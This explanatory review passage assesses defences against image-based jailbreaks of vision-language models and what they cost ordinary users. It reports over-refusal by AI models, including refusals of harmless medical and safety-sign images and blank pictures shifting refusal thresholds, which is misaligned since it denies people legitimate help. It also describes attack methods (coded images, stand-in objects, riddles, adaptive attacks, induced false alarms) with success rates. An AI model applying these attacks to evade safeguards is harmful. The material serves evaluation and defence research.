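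Frequent checks give the classifier many chances to make a mistake. The earlier version of the study tested its detector on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts and counted a prompt as flagged if any check raised an alarm. On LLaVA-1.5, the detector caught 98.5% of the harmful prompts. Its reported precision of 87.8% implies that it also flagged about 55 of the 400 harmless ones, or 14%. An answer of 256 tokens undergoes 16 checks. If each check gives a false alarm with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

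1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁶,

which reaches 14% when *q* is just under 1%. A false alarm need not cause a refusal, because the reminder also learned from harmless examples. The checks slowed LLaVA-1.5 by about 11%.

The study does not report an attack designed to keep the classifier's score low. An attacker who can use the whole model to compute the noise could try to keep that score low while also getting a harmful answer.

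### Are images the weaker channel?

The defences above have mostly been tested on small open models. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Azulay and colleagues tested the safety training and other protections that developers had built into six more capable models. They also compared each image attack with a similar text attack, which helps show whether images are easier to exploit.

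The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded when each of four attacks had up to five tries. One attack encodes the request in symbols. Two others replace something harmful in a picture with a harmless object or printed word, and both are compared with the same text version. The fourth uses riddles.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL (32B) | Qwen3-VL (235B) |
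|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in text | 10.7 | 5.7 | 15.1 | 89.3 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Code in images | 40.9 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 97.5 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Stand-ins in text | 8.1 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 58.8 | 39.0 | 29.5 |
| Stand-in objects in images | 4.1 | 11.5 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 41.1 | 35.6 |
| Stand-in words in images | 12.9 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 32.8 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| Riddles in text | 39.6 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 67.9 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
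| Riddles in images | 13.8 | 13.2 | 6.3 | 52.2 | 38.4 | 29.6 |

The image version succeeded more often in 11 of the 24 comparisons, and the text version in 13. Some gaps are tiny. Out of 159 requests, GPT-5.2's image and text results for coded requests differ by four, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by one. The results show large weaknesses in particular models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 with coded requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro with stand-ins, but they do not support a general claim that images are the weaker channel.

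Success rates can also hide differences in refusal. Across all tries, Haiku refused 95% of the coded requests in text but only 46% of those in images. It misunderstood another 37% of the image requests, which kept the attack's success rate down. For this attack, Haiku's safety training transferred poorly to images.

Misunderstanding also explains much of the result for riddles. When the riddles moved from text to images, Haiku's misunderstandings rose from 25% to 60% and its harmful answers fell from about 40% to 14%. Refusals did not increase, so the fall in harmful answers is not evidence that Haiku is safer with images.

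The gap between text and images also varied by subject. Coded requests about cybercrime succeeded on Haiku 6% of the time in text and 73% in images, while those about misinformation succeeded 33% of the time in both. The smaller categories contain fewer than 20 requests, so their percentages are less reliable.

Older attacks still worked too. FigStep, an image attack from 2023, succeeded on 45.9% of requests to Haiku, more than any of the four newer image attacks, but on only 3.8% of requests to GPT-5.2. Developers can evidently make models resist requests written in pictures, but some had done so much more thoroughly than others. Newer models have since replaced most of the six models tested, so these figures don't describe the best current ones.

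### What developers' own image tests measure

Developers' published scores look much better than these attack results. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a table on a benchmark-tracking site, covers GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5. Scores across six categories of harm range from 93.5, for o3 on hate, to 100. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scores 96.8 on hate, slightly below the older GPT-4o's 98.9.

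The table does not describe the test inputs, so these scores cannot show how the models respond to disguised requests. In OpenAI's preview system card for GPT-5.6, the main measure for disallowed content, "not_unsafe", checks only that the model did not produce disallowed output. A model that misreads a harmful picture and gives an irrelevant answer would pass such a test, as would a model that refuses. OpenAI also reports that its standard text tests had become too easy to measure further progress, so it built harder ones from cases that its models had handled poorly. A score of 99 on an image test may likewise reflect an easy test.

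OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. The same applies to image tests, because a model can refuse nearly every direct request and still answer when the same request is presented as a code or riddle.

### Checking the answer

An answer usually has to be understandable to be useful to an attacker, however well the request was hidden. A text guard that reads only the answer can therefore screen it without decoding the picture. If a plain request and a picture full of symbols lead to the same answer, the guard must give the same verdict in both cases.

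Azulay and colleagues tested output screening with a small version of Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters), which rates text as safe, controversial or unsafe while the model is writing it. They ran it on answers from the attack that encodes requests in images, and counted both "controversial" and "unsafe" as detections. The guard flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. In their lay summary, the team writes that a text classifier catches "the vast majority" of successful attacks and closes most of the gap.

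That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The guard had to distinguish harmful answers from refusals, which usually look very different. The test included no useful answers to harmless requests, such as a chemistry lesson or a news summary about a bombing, so it does not measure how often ordinary users would face false alarms. It also covered only one of the four attacks. In the attacks with stand-ins, an answer might keep using the innocent name, and a guard that reads only the answer might not detect what that name refers to.

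Repeated attempts also weaken an output guard. Suppose that a guard catches each harmful answer with probability *d*, independently of the others. If the model gives *k* harmful answers to the same request, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − *d*^*k*.

If a guard detected 90% of harmful answers (an invented rate), one harmful answer would have a 10% chance of passing. With five harmful answers, the chance that at least one passed would be 41% if the guard's misses were independent. In practice, a guard will probably miss similar answers together, so the increase may be smaller. An operator still needs a model with a low attack success rate as well as a good guard, and limiting repeated attempts helps.

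Anthropic has tested output screening on a much larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it, so the system can stop the answer partway through. The input classifier catches attempts to get around the output check, such as requests for a disguised answer.

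Classifiers that check the request and the answer separately can miss harm that is clear only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore tests an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the request. It is mainly meant to stop reconstruction attacks, in which pieces that look harmless on their own form a harmful whole.

Human testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older two-classifier system over 695,000 queries, or about 0.019 per thousand. In the system with the exchange classifier, they found one universal attack, a method that works across many requests, after 100 hours. Anthropic set the classifiers' thresholds to refuse only 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

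This is better evidence than a fixed set of attacks would give, because the testers could change their approach when something failed. But neither result is specific to images. If part of a request is in a picture, an exchange classifier would have to process the picture too, or it would judge the answer against an incomplete request. A classifier that processes pictures could have some of the same weaknesses as other guards that read images.

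*GuardTrace-VL* (2025) points out that a model's written reasoning can contain unsafe material even when its final answer does not, for example a biased inference about a person in a photograph. The paper's guard checks the question, the picture, the reasoning and the answer. Checking the reasoning matters most when users can read it, because a guard that checks only the final answer would let unsafe reasoning through.

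### When the answer is itself an image

Screening an image generator's output requires an image safety classifier, because a text guard cannot read pictures. OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a monitor that checks all text and images sent to the generator and blocks the request if any of them violates policy. The monitor then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI says the newer GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst also analyses uploaded images and prompts together to find harmful edits.

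These earlier checks reduce the number of harmful pictures that reach the last one. But the last check has the same weaknesses as any other image safety classifier, and a safety symbol drawn into the picture might still mislead it.

When a filter fails, the outcome depends on the generator behind it. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tests two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On the T2ISafety benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

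According to *A Safety Report*, Nano Banana Pro often changes a prompt to make the picture milder. Seedream tends either to block the request or to let it through unchanged, and the pictures that get past its filters are often highly toxic. A generator that makes milder pictures leaves less for the final classifier to catch and does less harm when the classifier misses something.

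## What do these defences cost people with harmless images?

A system may refuse a harmless request, answer it from an image that has lost some of its content, or take longer and use more computing power. Researchers report refusals far more often than the other two problems. They usually measure refusals on harmless requests chosen because they look or sound dangerous, so the rates are much higher than an ordinary user would experience.

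### How often do models refuse harmless images?

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure over-refusal on images. It has 300 pairs of a picture and a question, in three equal groups. In the first group, the picture contains something that looks dangerous but hardly matters, such as a gun shop on a map. In the second, the picture is meant to oppose the harm it shows, such as a scene of domestic violence under a prohibition sign. In the third, the request has an unlikely harmful reading. For example, one pair combines a picture of a girl holding a parrot with a question about whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

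Li and colleagues tested 20 model versions that are now old. Through the developers' programming interfaces, GPT-4o refused 8% of the questions and Claude 3 Opus refused 31%. On Claude's website, Claude 3 Opus refused 76%, including 95 of the 100 questions about pictures that opposed harm. The website may have used extra filters, but they could not check this. Some refusals may also have been reasonable, because most annotators thought 9% of the questions had no harmless answer.

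Misreading the pictures explained only some of the refusals. The team examined 30 cases from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which described the pictures incorrectly about 35% of the time. When a picture only looked dangerous, an accurate written description often led the model to answer. In the other two groups, the models mostly still refused, even after the researchers described the picture and explained what the user wanted.

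Newer open models still have this problem. In the tests of the paired-request detector described earlier, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3 left 20% to 28% of MOSSBench questions unanswered with no defence added.

Models refuse harmless pictures of plain text much less often. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe images of written instructions. When the instructions were harmless, such as how to make a cake, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused none, and only Llama 4 Scout refused more than 2%.

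When the instructions were harmful, GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of the images and GPT-5 only 2.8%. A moderator or teacher might have a good reason to ask for such a description, but the description can also repeat the harmful text. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted models to describe the image and warn about its content. No model did both in more than 12.9% of cases. GPT-5 did both in 2.2%, so its low refusal rate does not mean that it handled these images well.

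### Can an unrelated picture change the refusal rate?

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (September 2026) tested what happens when the picture has nothing to do with the request. They sent 17 open models 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, each with and without a plain white picture. None of the requests mentions an image. They tested five of the models with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

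| Model | Harmless requests refused, without → with the blank picture | Harmful requests refused, without → with the blank picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2B), Instruct | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B), Instruct | 50.3% → 77.6% | 96.9% → 98.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B), Thinking | 50.8% → 27.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% |
| MiMo-VL (7B), reasoning on | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% |
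| Qwen3.8 (27B), reasoning on | 40.9% → 45.3% | 92.7% → 91.6% |

To interpret such changes, the team used signal detection theory, which separates how well a model tells two kinds of request apart from how readily it refuses. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

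separation: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ · [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a separation of 0. A lower threshold means that it refuses more overall.

The blank picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. Even two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model moved in opposite directions. Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect, but adding harmless text with the same number of tokens as the image usually had a much smaller effect or the opposite one. An operator who measures over-refusal on text alone therefore cannot assume that the result holds for people who attach pictures.

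### Do defences separate harmful from harmless requests, or just refuse more?

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 28 defences on LLaVA-1.5, some of which combined others. They concluded that some defences make a model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike, while others help it tell the two apart.

These results are based on the probability that the model gave to "refuse" when asked whether it should comply with a request. Without a defence, the 13-billion-parameter version gave an average of 0.41 for harmless requests and 0.60 for harmful ones. A reminder to act responsibly raised these averages to 0.47 and 0.72. Replacing the picture with a written description raised the average for harmful requests to 0.71, while the average for harmless ones barely changed, at 0.40.

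The model's actual answers followed this division less closely. The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version on MOSSBench questions and harmful variants of them. The last column shows the result of applying the separation formula to the published percentages.

| Defence | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Separation, *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 97% | 0.8 |
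| Reminder to act responsibly | 32% | 96% | 1.3 |
| Description replaces the picture | 34% | 94% | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuning on SPA-VL and general data | 50% | 88% | 1.2 |
| The same fine-tuning, with the reminder | 61% | 72% | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard and general data | 76% | 58% | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard alone | 90% | 21% | 0.5 |
| Description replaces the picture, with the reminder | 93% | 16% | 0.5 |

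The test used about 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, so differences of a few tenths in the last column mean little. The four defences that refused the most harmful requests distinguished them from harmless ones about as well as the undefended model, or worse. They improved safety in this test mainly by refusing more requests of both kinds. Mixing general examples into the VLGuard training raised the share of harmless requests answered from 21% to 58%.

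How well a defence appears to work can depend on which harmless requests are used to test it. On MM-SafetyBench, whose harmless requests are less likely to provoke a refusal, fine-tuning on SPA-VL with the reminder raised refusals of harmful requests from 6% to 56%, while the model still answered 93% of harmless ones. Separation rose from 0.5 to 1.6. On the other test, the same defence seemed to raise refusals indiscriminately.

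Long and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry", a method that can be misleading. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching with model judges on written requests. For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges gave 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%.

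In the same study, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless but risky-sounding written requests sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the over-refusals therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model would not have removed them.

### Why can a low false-alarm rate still affect many people?

Most people who upload images have no harmful purpose, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 100,000 uploads are harmful, and a guard catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It stops 90 harmful images and 4,995 harmless ones.

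If π is the share of uploads that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the guard catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged images that are really harmful is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

In the example, 90 of the 5,085 flagged images are harmful, or 1.8%. Catching every harmful image would raise this share only to 2.0%. The guard would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% to stop no more harmless images than harmful ones. Anthropic's target for its text classifiers is close to that, at 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but many image defences have much higher false-alarm rates. For instance, the small image classifier in Q-MLLM wrongly flagged 3.6% of neutral pictures.

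This problem doesn't show up in benchmark scores because benchmarks contain so many harmful images. About 40% of the images in UnsafeBench are unsafe. With that mix, the guard in the example would have an F1 score of 0.91, but on the 100,000 uploads it would score 0.03.

Adding a second guard can reduce the number of harmless images blocked. If both guards had the same error rates, their errors were independent, and the system blocked only images that both flagged, it would stop 81 harmful images and about 250 harmless ones. Real guards often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

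The harm also depends on what happens after a false alarm. If a flag only makes the model describe the picture and answer again, as in ECSO, the 4,995 people wait longer but still get an answer. If the flag blocks the upload or leads to a warning on their account, the same error rate does much more harm.

### What do people lose when they still get an answer?

When a defence blurs, masks or describes an image before the model answers, the user may get a confident answer based on incomplete information. They may not notice the problem, whereas a refusal would at least tell them that something went wrong.

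Long and colleagues measured some of this loss with MM-Vet, a test of ordinary image skills. When the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 received a description in place of the picture, its total score fell from 33.6 to 30.2. Recognition fell from 37.9 to 30.4 and general knowledge from 21.3 to 14.4. Scores for spatial questions and maths did not fall, and the score for reading text rose slightly, from 26.5 to 28.3. The instruction for writing the description included a request for any visible text, which may explain why the reading score did not fall.

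Masking part of the picture lowered the same model's reading score from 26.5 to 22.0 but raised the smaller version's from 18.7 to 19.4, so the effect on reading is uncertain. Both versions read poorly even without masking, so these results are weak evidence about a current model that reads invoices well. Dyslexify provides much stronger evidence that text-blind encoders lose reading ability.

Extra processing mainly delays people with harmless requests. In Long and colleagues' timings of the smaller LLaVA-1.5, a harmless request took 3.56 seconds without a defence and 4.88 seconds when the model first described the picture. A harmful request took 3.51 seconds without a defence and 1.89 seconds with fine-tuning and the reminder, because refusals are short. Averaging both kinds of request would hide the delay for harmless ones.

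Longer answers can also raise these times. Fine-tuning alone raised the time for harmless requests to 4.36 seconds. It adds no separate step, so the model probably wrote more.

At the speeds measured for LLaVA-1.5, describing all 100,000 uploads in the example would add about 37 hours of processing. Describing only those that the guard flagged would add less than two hours.

### Which everyday uses are most affected?

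Researchers have directly measured the downsides of these defences for only a few kinds of harmless image. For other kinds, one has to infer them from how the defence works.

| Use | Defence likely to cause trouble | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Classifiers that screen for biology | Refusals by Claude Fable 5, though not which safeguard caused them |
| News photographs | Violence and hate filters that ignore context | No rate for news photographs, so the harm is inferred |
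| Product logos | Masking of detected logos | Nothing on questions about products, so the harm is inferred |
| Safety signs | Safety training, masking, text-blind encoders | Refusals of pictures that oppose harm, on models from 2024 |
| Screenshots | Transcription followed by a text guard | Blocking of harmless requests that sound harmful, but not of ordinary screenshots |
| Documents | Text-blind encoders and blurring of text | Loss of accuracy on single words, but not on whole documents |

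**Medical images.** The clearest figures come from *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026). Claude Fable 5 refused 71 of 171 questions about microscope images of tissue (41.5%) and 32 of 400 about specialist clinical images (8.0%). Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, refused none of the tissue questions. The study reports no substantial refusals by Fable 5 on two sets of radiology images.

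Fable 5 correctly answered only about 17% of the 171 tissue questions, compared with 21.6% for the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was right on 29.3% of the questions it did answer.

The pictures probably did not cause most of these refusals. Fable 5 also refused 17.4% of the questions in a written medical exam, and many of the refused questions, with or without pictures, concerned basic biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt for topics including biology and chemistry. It also reports that a weaker model answered the flagged prompts or the system refused them. Okonkwo and colleagues could not confirm from outside that these classifiers caused the refusals, and they found no pattern in which tissue questions Fable 5 refused.

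The figures also predate an update to the safeguards that Anthropic announced in August (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In Anthropic's own testing, the update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. That testing covered Anthropic's products as a whole, so it does not give a new refusal rate for medical images.

News photographs of war show injuries, weapons and extremist flags, and a classifier with a fixed "violence" label cannot exempt them. A guard that reads a policy could exempt them, but most of those tested in *PolicyShiftGuard* returned the same verdict whatever the policy allowed. Masking would also remove a photo agency's mark, which a reader may need to trace the picture's source.

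**Logos and signs.** A shopper who asks which company made a pair of shoes needs the logo that a masking defence would cover. Transcription has a different weakness, because models often report a brand name as printed text when the logo contains no writing. To interpret a prohibition sign, a model has to understand both the symbol and what it forbids. MOSSBench shows that older models often reacted to the forbidden act alone. A defence that hides the sign could make this worse by leaving only the dangerous scene visible, though nobody seems to have tested this.

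**Screenshots and documents.** DUAL-Bench suggests that models alone rarely refuse harmless writing in a picture. But a cautious text guard that receives the transcript can block harmless writing that sounds alarming. In *Blind, Not Weak*, WildGuard blocked most such requests when it received the raw transcript, while Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate rose only slightly. The choice of guard can therefore matter more to a person with a screenshot than the decision to transcribe it. For someone with a contract or a receipt, a defence that removes writing is a greater danger than a false alarm.

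### Can an attacker cause false alarms on purpose?

All the false alarms described so far were accidental. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, presented in August 2026, tested whether an attacker could cause them deliberately by altering harmless photographs so that guard models would reject them. This could affect people other than the attacker. For example, someone might download an altered holiday picture, upload it with an ordinary question, and find the request blocked.

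The targets were Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard, QwenGuard and ShieldVLM. These guards flagged almost none of the original photographs, but they flagged between 70% and 86% of the altered ones, depending on the guard, the photographs and the strength of the change. The attacker achieved this without knowing what the user would ask. The paper's abstract gives the top rate as 84%, but its results table has one figure of 85.9%, for QwenGuard. The attacker could also choose which category the guard reported, such as violent crime, and this worked in about four out of five attempts on Llama Guard 3 Vision.

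The attacker had full access to each guard, including its weights. That is realistic for these four, which anyone can download, but not for a commercial service that keeps its classifier private. Altered pictures also rarely worked on a guard other than the one they were made for, with success rates below 4%. The result is therefore a serious warning for operators who use a published guard unchanged, but it is much weaker evidence about operators with private or modified guards.

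Simple image processing gave limited protection. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and the most effective kind of smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. Stronger processing might remove more of the attacker's alteration, but it could also remove small text from harmless images.

Requiring two different guards to agree before blocking an image should prevent most of these false alarms, because an alteration that triggers one guard seldom triggers another, though the study did not test this. The rule would also let a harmful image through whenever either guard missed it. With the invented guards from the earlier example, the share of harmful images stopped would fall from 90% to 81%.

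## How can one tell whether a defence would hold against a real attacker?

Some of a guarded system's refusals come from the guard and some from the model, but published evaluations usually count them all as successes of the defence. An operator who puts the same guard in front of a model that refuses less often may therefore get much less protection than the results suggest.

### Counting the guard's refusals and the model's separately

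Separating the two costs an evaluator almost nothing. The evaluator counts exact copies of the guard's fixed message as blocks, then uses a judge model to find refusals among the remaining answers. If the guard blocks *G* requests and the model refuses *M* of those that get through, the guard's share of the refusals is

*G* / (*G* + *M*).

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the August 2026 study that compared guards on text and images, Zhang and colleagues calculated this share for WildGuard, a text-only guard. They put it in front of two open models, InternVL3 and Pixtral, and sent 100 harmful requests in each setting. The requests in the last two rows of the table were disguised as computer code or formal logic.

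| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

A results table would normally describe all three settings in the same way. The first two can occur in real use, but the third cannot, because an attacker who disguises a request does not send the plain version along with it.

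Measuring how much harm a guard prevents requires comparing the same model with and without it. The share of requests the guard blocks is not enough, because the model might have refused some of them anyway. WildGuard blocked 28 of the 100 requests that reached InternVL3 disguised as code, but attack success fell by only nine percentage points, from 57% to 48%. Across both models and both disguises, it fell by 9 to 20 points.

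A response can also be both a refusal and harmful. In 259 of 5,000 responses, one judge found a refusal and another found harmful content, because the model had declined and then partly answered. Evaluators therefore have to count harmful answers directly rather than subtract refusals from the total.

### What a text guard's blindness to images costs

The study compared plainly worded requests sent as text and as pictures, and also measured how many attacks succeeded. Every picture came with the same neutral sentence, so the text-only guards received identical input each time.

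| Guard | Blocked out of 100, text → image | Attack success on InternVL3, text → image | Attack success on Pixtral, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 5% → 8% | 45% → 60% |
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 → 0 | 0% → 7% | 0% → 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 → 0 | 5% → 9% | 9% → 61% |
| GuardReasoner-VL (reads images) | 99 → 98 or 99 | 0% → 0% | 1% → 2% |

InternVL3 refused most of these requests even without a guard, which hid the failure of the two text-only guards. Pixtral refused few of them, so most of the attacks succeeded when the guards failed. An evaluator who tested only InternVL3 could easily have concluded that WildGuard protects against requests in images.

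Guards that can read the requests they receive also block some harmless ones. When the requests were sent as text, WildGuard blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen to sound risky and 13 of 100 ordinary ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 10 and 1. When they were sent as pictures, GuardReasoner-VL blocked 81 and 11, so an operator who switches to it will also block some ordinary users' requests.

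### When the test reveals the request to the defence

The 99% share comes from an error in how researchers run tests. A test record often holds two versions of a request: the disguised one that the attacker sends, and the plain one that the judge needs to decide whether the answer is harmful. If the test program also passes the plain version to the defence, the defence gets help that an attacker would never give it.

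Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this help on three kinds of defence. Each cell shows attack success without the help, then with it.

| Defence | InternVL3, code | InternVL3, logic | Pixtral, code | Pixtral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 48% → 1% | 25% → 1% | 44% → 1% | 31% → 1% |
| ECSO | 48% → 12% | 43% → 26% | 52% → 29% | 47% → 35% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2% → 3% | 30% → 33% | 2% → 3% | 47% → 49% |

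SemanticSmooth gains nothing because it generates its candidate answers from reworded versions of the disguised request and uses the plain request only to choose between them.

The largest effect was on ECSO with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and requests disguised as code. ECSO does nothing unless the input includes an image, so the team compared attack success without an image and with an unrelated one. With the help, attaching the image lowered attack success from 68% to 5%, a benefit of 63 percentage points. Without the help, the benefit was 3 points and not statistically significant. These two results came from different days. When the team ran both versions together, the benefit without the help was 11 points, again not significant. The 3-point figure is therefore imprecise, but most of the original benefit still disappears without the help.

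Without help, ECSO had a significant benefit in only three of seven combinations of hosted model and disguise, ranging from 15 to 27 points. The team's tests with blank images also used the help, so they do not show that attaching a blank image makes ECSO effective in real use.

Zhang and colleagues predicted that giving ECSO the plain request would help most when it judges whether its first answer is harmful. They tested this by giving the plain request to one step at a time. It made no significant difference at the judging step or when the model described the picture. At the last step, where the model writes a new answer, it lowered attack success for requests disguised as code from 48% to 30% for InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% for Pixtral. Attack success fell because the test replaced the disguised request with the plain one in the prompt that the model finally answered, which is much easier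 to refuse, and not because ECSO had become better at recognising the attack. For requests disguised as logic, the plain request had no significant effect at any single step.

The mistake is easy to make because MM-SafetyBench, for example, stores the plain request beside the attacker's text without marking which is which. The team read its code and that of four other test programs, and found no other published result that had benefited from the mistake, so the evidence points more to a risk in the tools than to a widespread error. A second run of the whole experiment gave the same ordering of the three defences, though one of ECSO's gaps shrank from 23 points to 10.

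### Comparing defences under one set of rules

Defences are easier to compare when they are tested under the same rules, unlike the earlier figures, which were scored differently. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks and four defences on six older open models, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The defences were VLGuard and AdaShield, both mentioned earlier; JailGuard, which alters the input several times and compares the answers; and CIDER, which removes noise from the image and checks how much its similarity to the text changes.

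| Average attack success | Request written in the picture (FigStep) | Faint pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, six models | 25.1% | 36.5% |
| VLGuard, four models | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| AdaShield, six models | 0.9% | not tested |
| CIDER, six models | not tested | 4.3% |
| JailGuard, six models | 12.0% | 24.1% |

Judging by its averages, VLGuard looks like the best all-round choice, but its results differ greatly between models. After VLGuard training, no attack in the benchmark succeeded on the two LLaVA models, while FigStep still succeeded on 33% of requests to Qwen-VL, down from 42%.

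The team also measured ordinary ability with MM-Vet, on a scale from 0 to 1. CIDER lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 0.31 to 0.19, and JailGuard lowered Qwen-VL's from 0.49 to 0.25. The paper's table also shows that AdaShield lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 0.31 to 0.15. The paper describes AdaShield's effect on usefulness as minimal or positive, which is true for most of the models but not for LLaVA-1.5.

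Changing the judge affected the measured success rate as much as some of the defences did. Without a defence, FigStep's average success rate was 51.7% when GPT-4 judged the responses and 25.1% when the HarmBench classifier did. Weng and colleagues suspect that the models often described the harmful writing without acting on it, and that only GPT-4 counted this as harmful. Some of the low rates were also due to models misunderstanding the task. InstructBLIP, for example, often just repeated the text in the picture.

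*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of comparison to 13 attacks and 15 defences. On GPT-4o, JailGuard cut the success rate of an attack that distracts the model from 23.0% to 3.1%, but barely affected an attack that encodes the request (56.6% to 56.1%). MLLM-Protector, which screens and rewrites answers, cut the distraction attack only to 14.9% but the encoding attack to 0.3%. A buyer who saw results for only one of these attacks would choose the wrong defence for the other. The paper defines input defences as receiving only the attacker's version of a request. This is the right rule, but an evaluator still has to check that the program follows it.

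### Why do fixed attacks overstate protection?

All the attacks in these benchmarks existed before the evaluator chose a defence to test, but a real attacker can study the defence first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works.

The earlier formula for best-of-suite success can express the difference. Let *A*₀ be a fixed set of attacks and *A* everything the attacker is able to try. Since *A* includes *A*₀,

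(1/|*B*|) · Σ_b max_{a in A₀} *s*ₐ(*b*) ≤ (1/|*B*|) · Σ_b max_{a in A} *s*ₐ(*b*).

A benchmark measures how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds, but a real attacker can choose attacks outside that set. A fixed test can therefore prove that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong. If none of 100 fixed attacks succeeds, the usual 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3%, but this limit applies only to further attacks drawn from the same source.

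A defence that stops nearly all fixed attacks can still fail against attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences. For two defences that add instructions to the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%.

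Separate filters did little better. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The attacker in these tests received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service could withhold. But participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants also beat every filter. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless or unskilled attackers.

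Later tests found smaller gaps in the same direction. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded 50% of the time on an undefended system and still succeeded 39.9% and 35.2% of the time against two defences, one of which was Llama Guard 3.

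These experiments used text, so their rates do not carry over to image defences, which may well be easier to break. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple automated methods have long defeated defences for image classifiers more reliably than people could, because an attacker can adjust pixels in tiny steps. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models and reports that a trained attacker, without being adapted to the defences, still succeeded on 49% to 64% of requests to GPT-4o with each of four existing defences in place.

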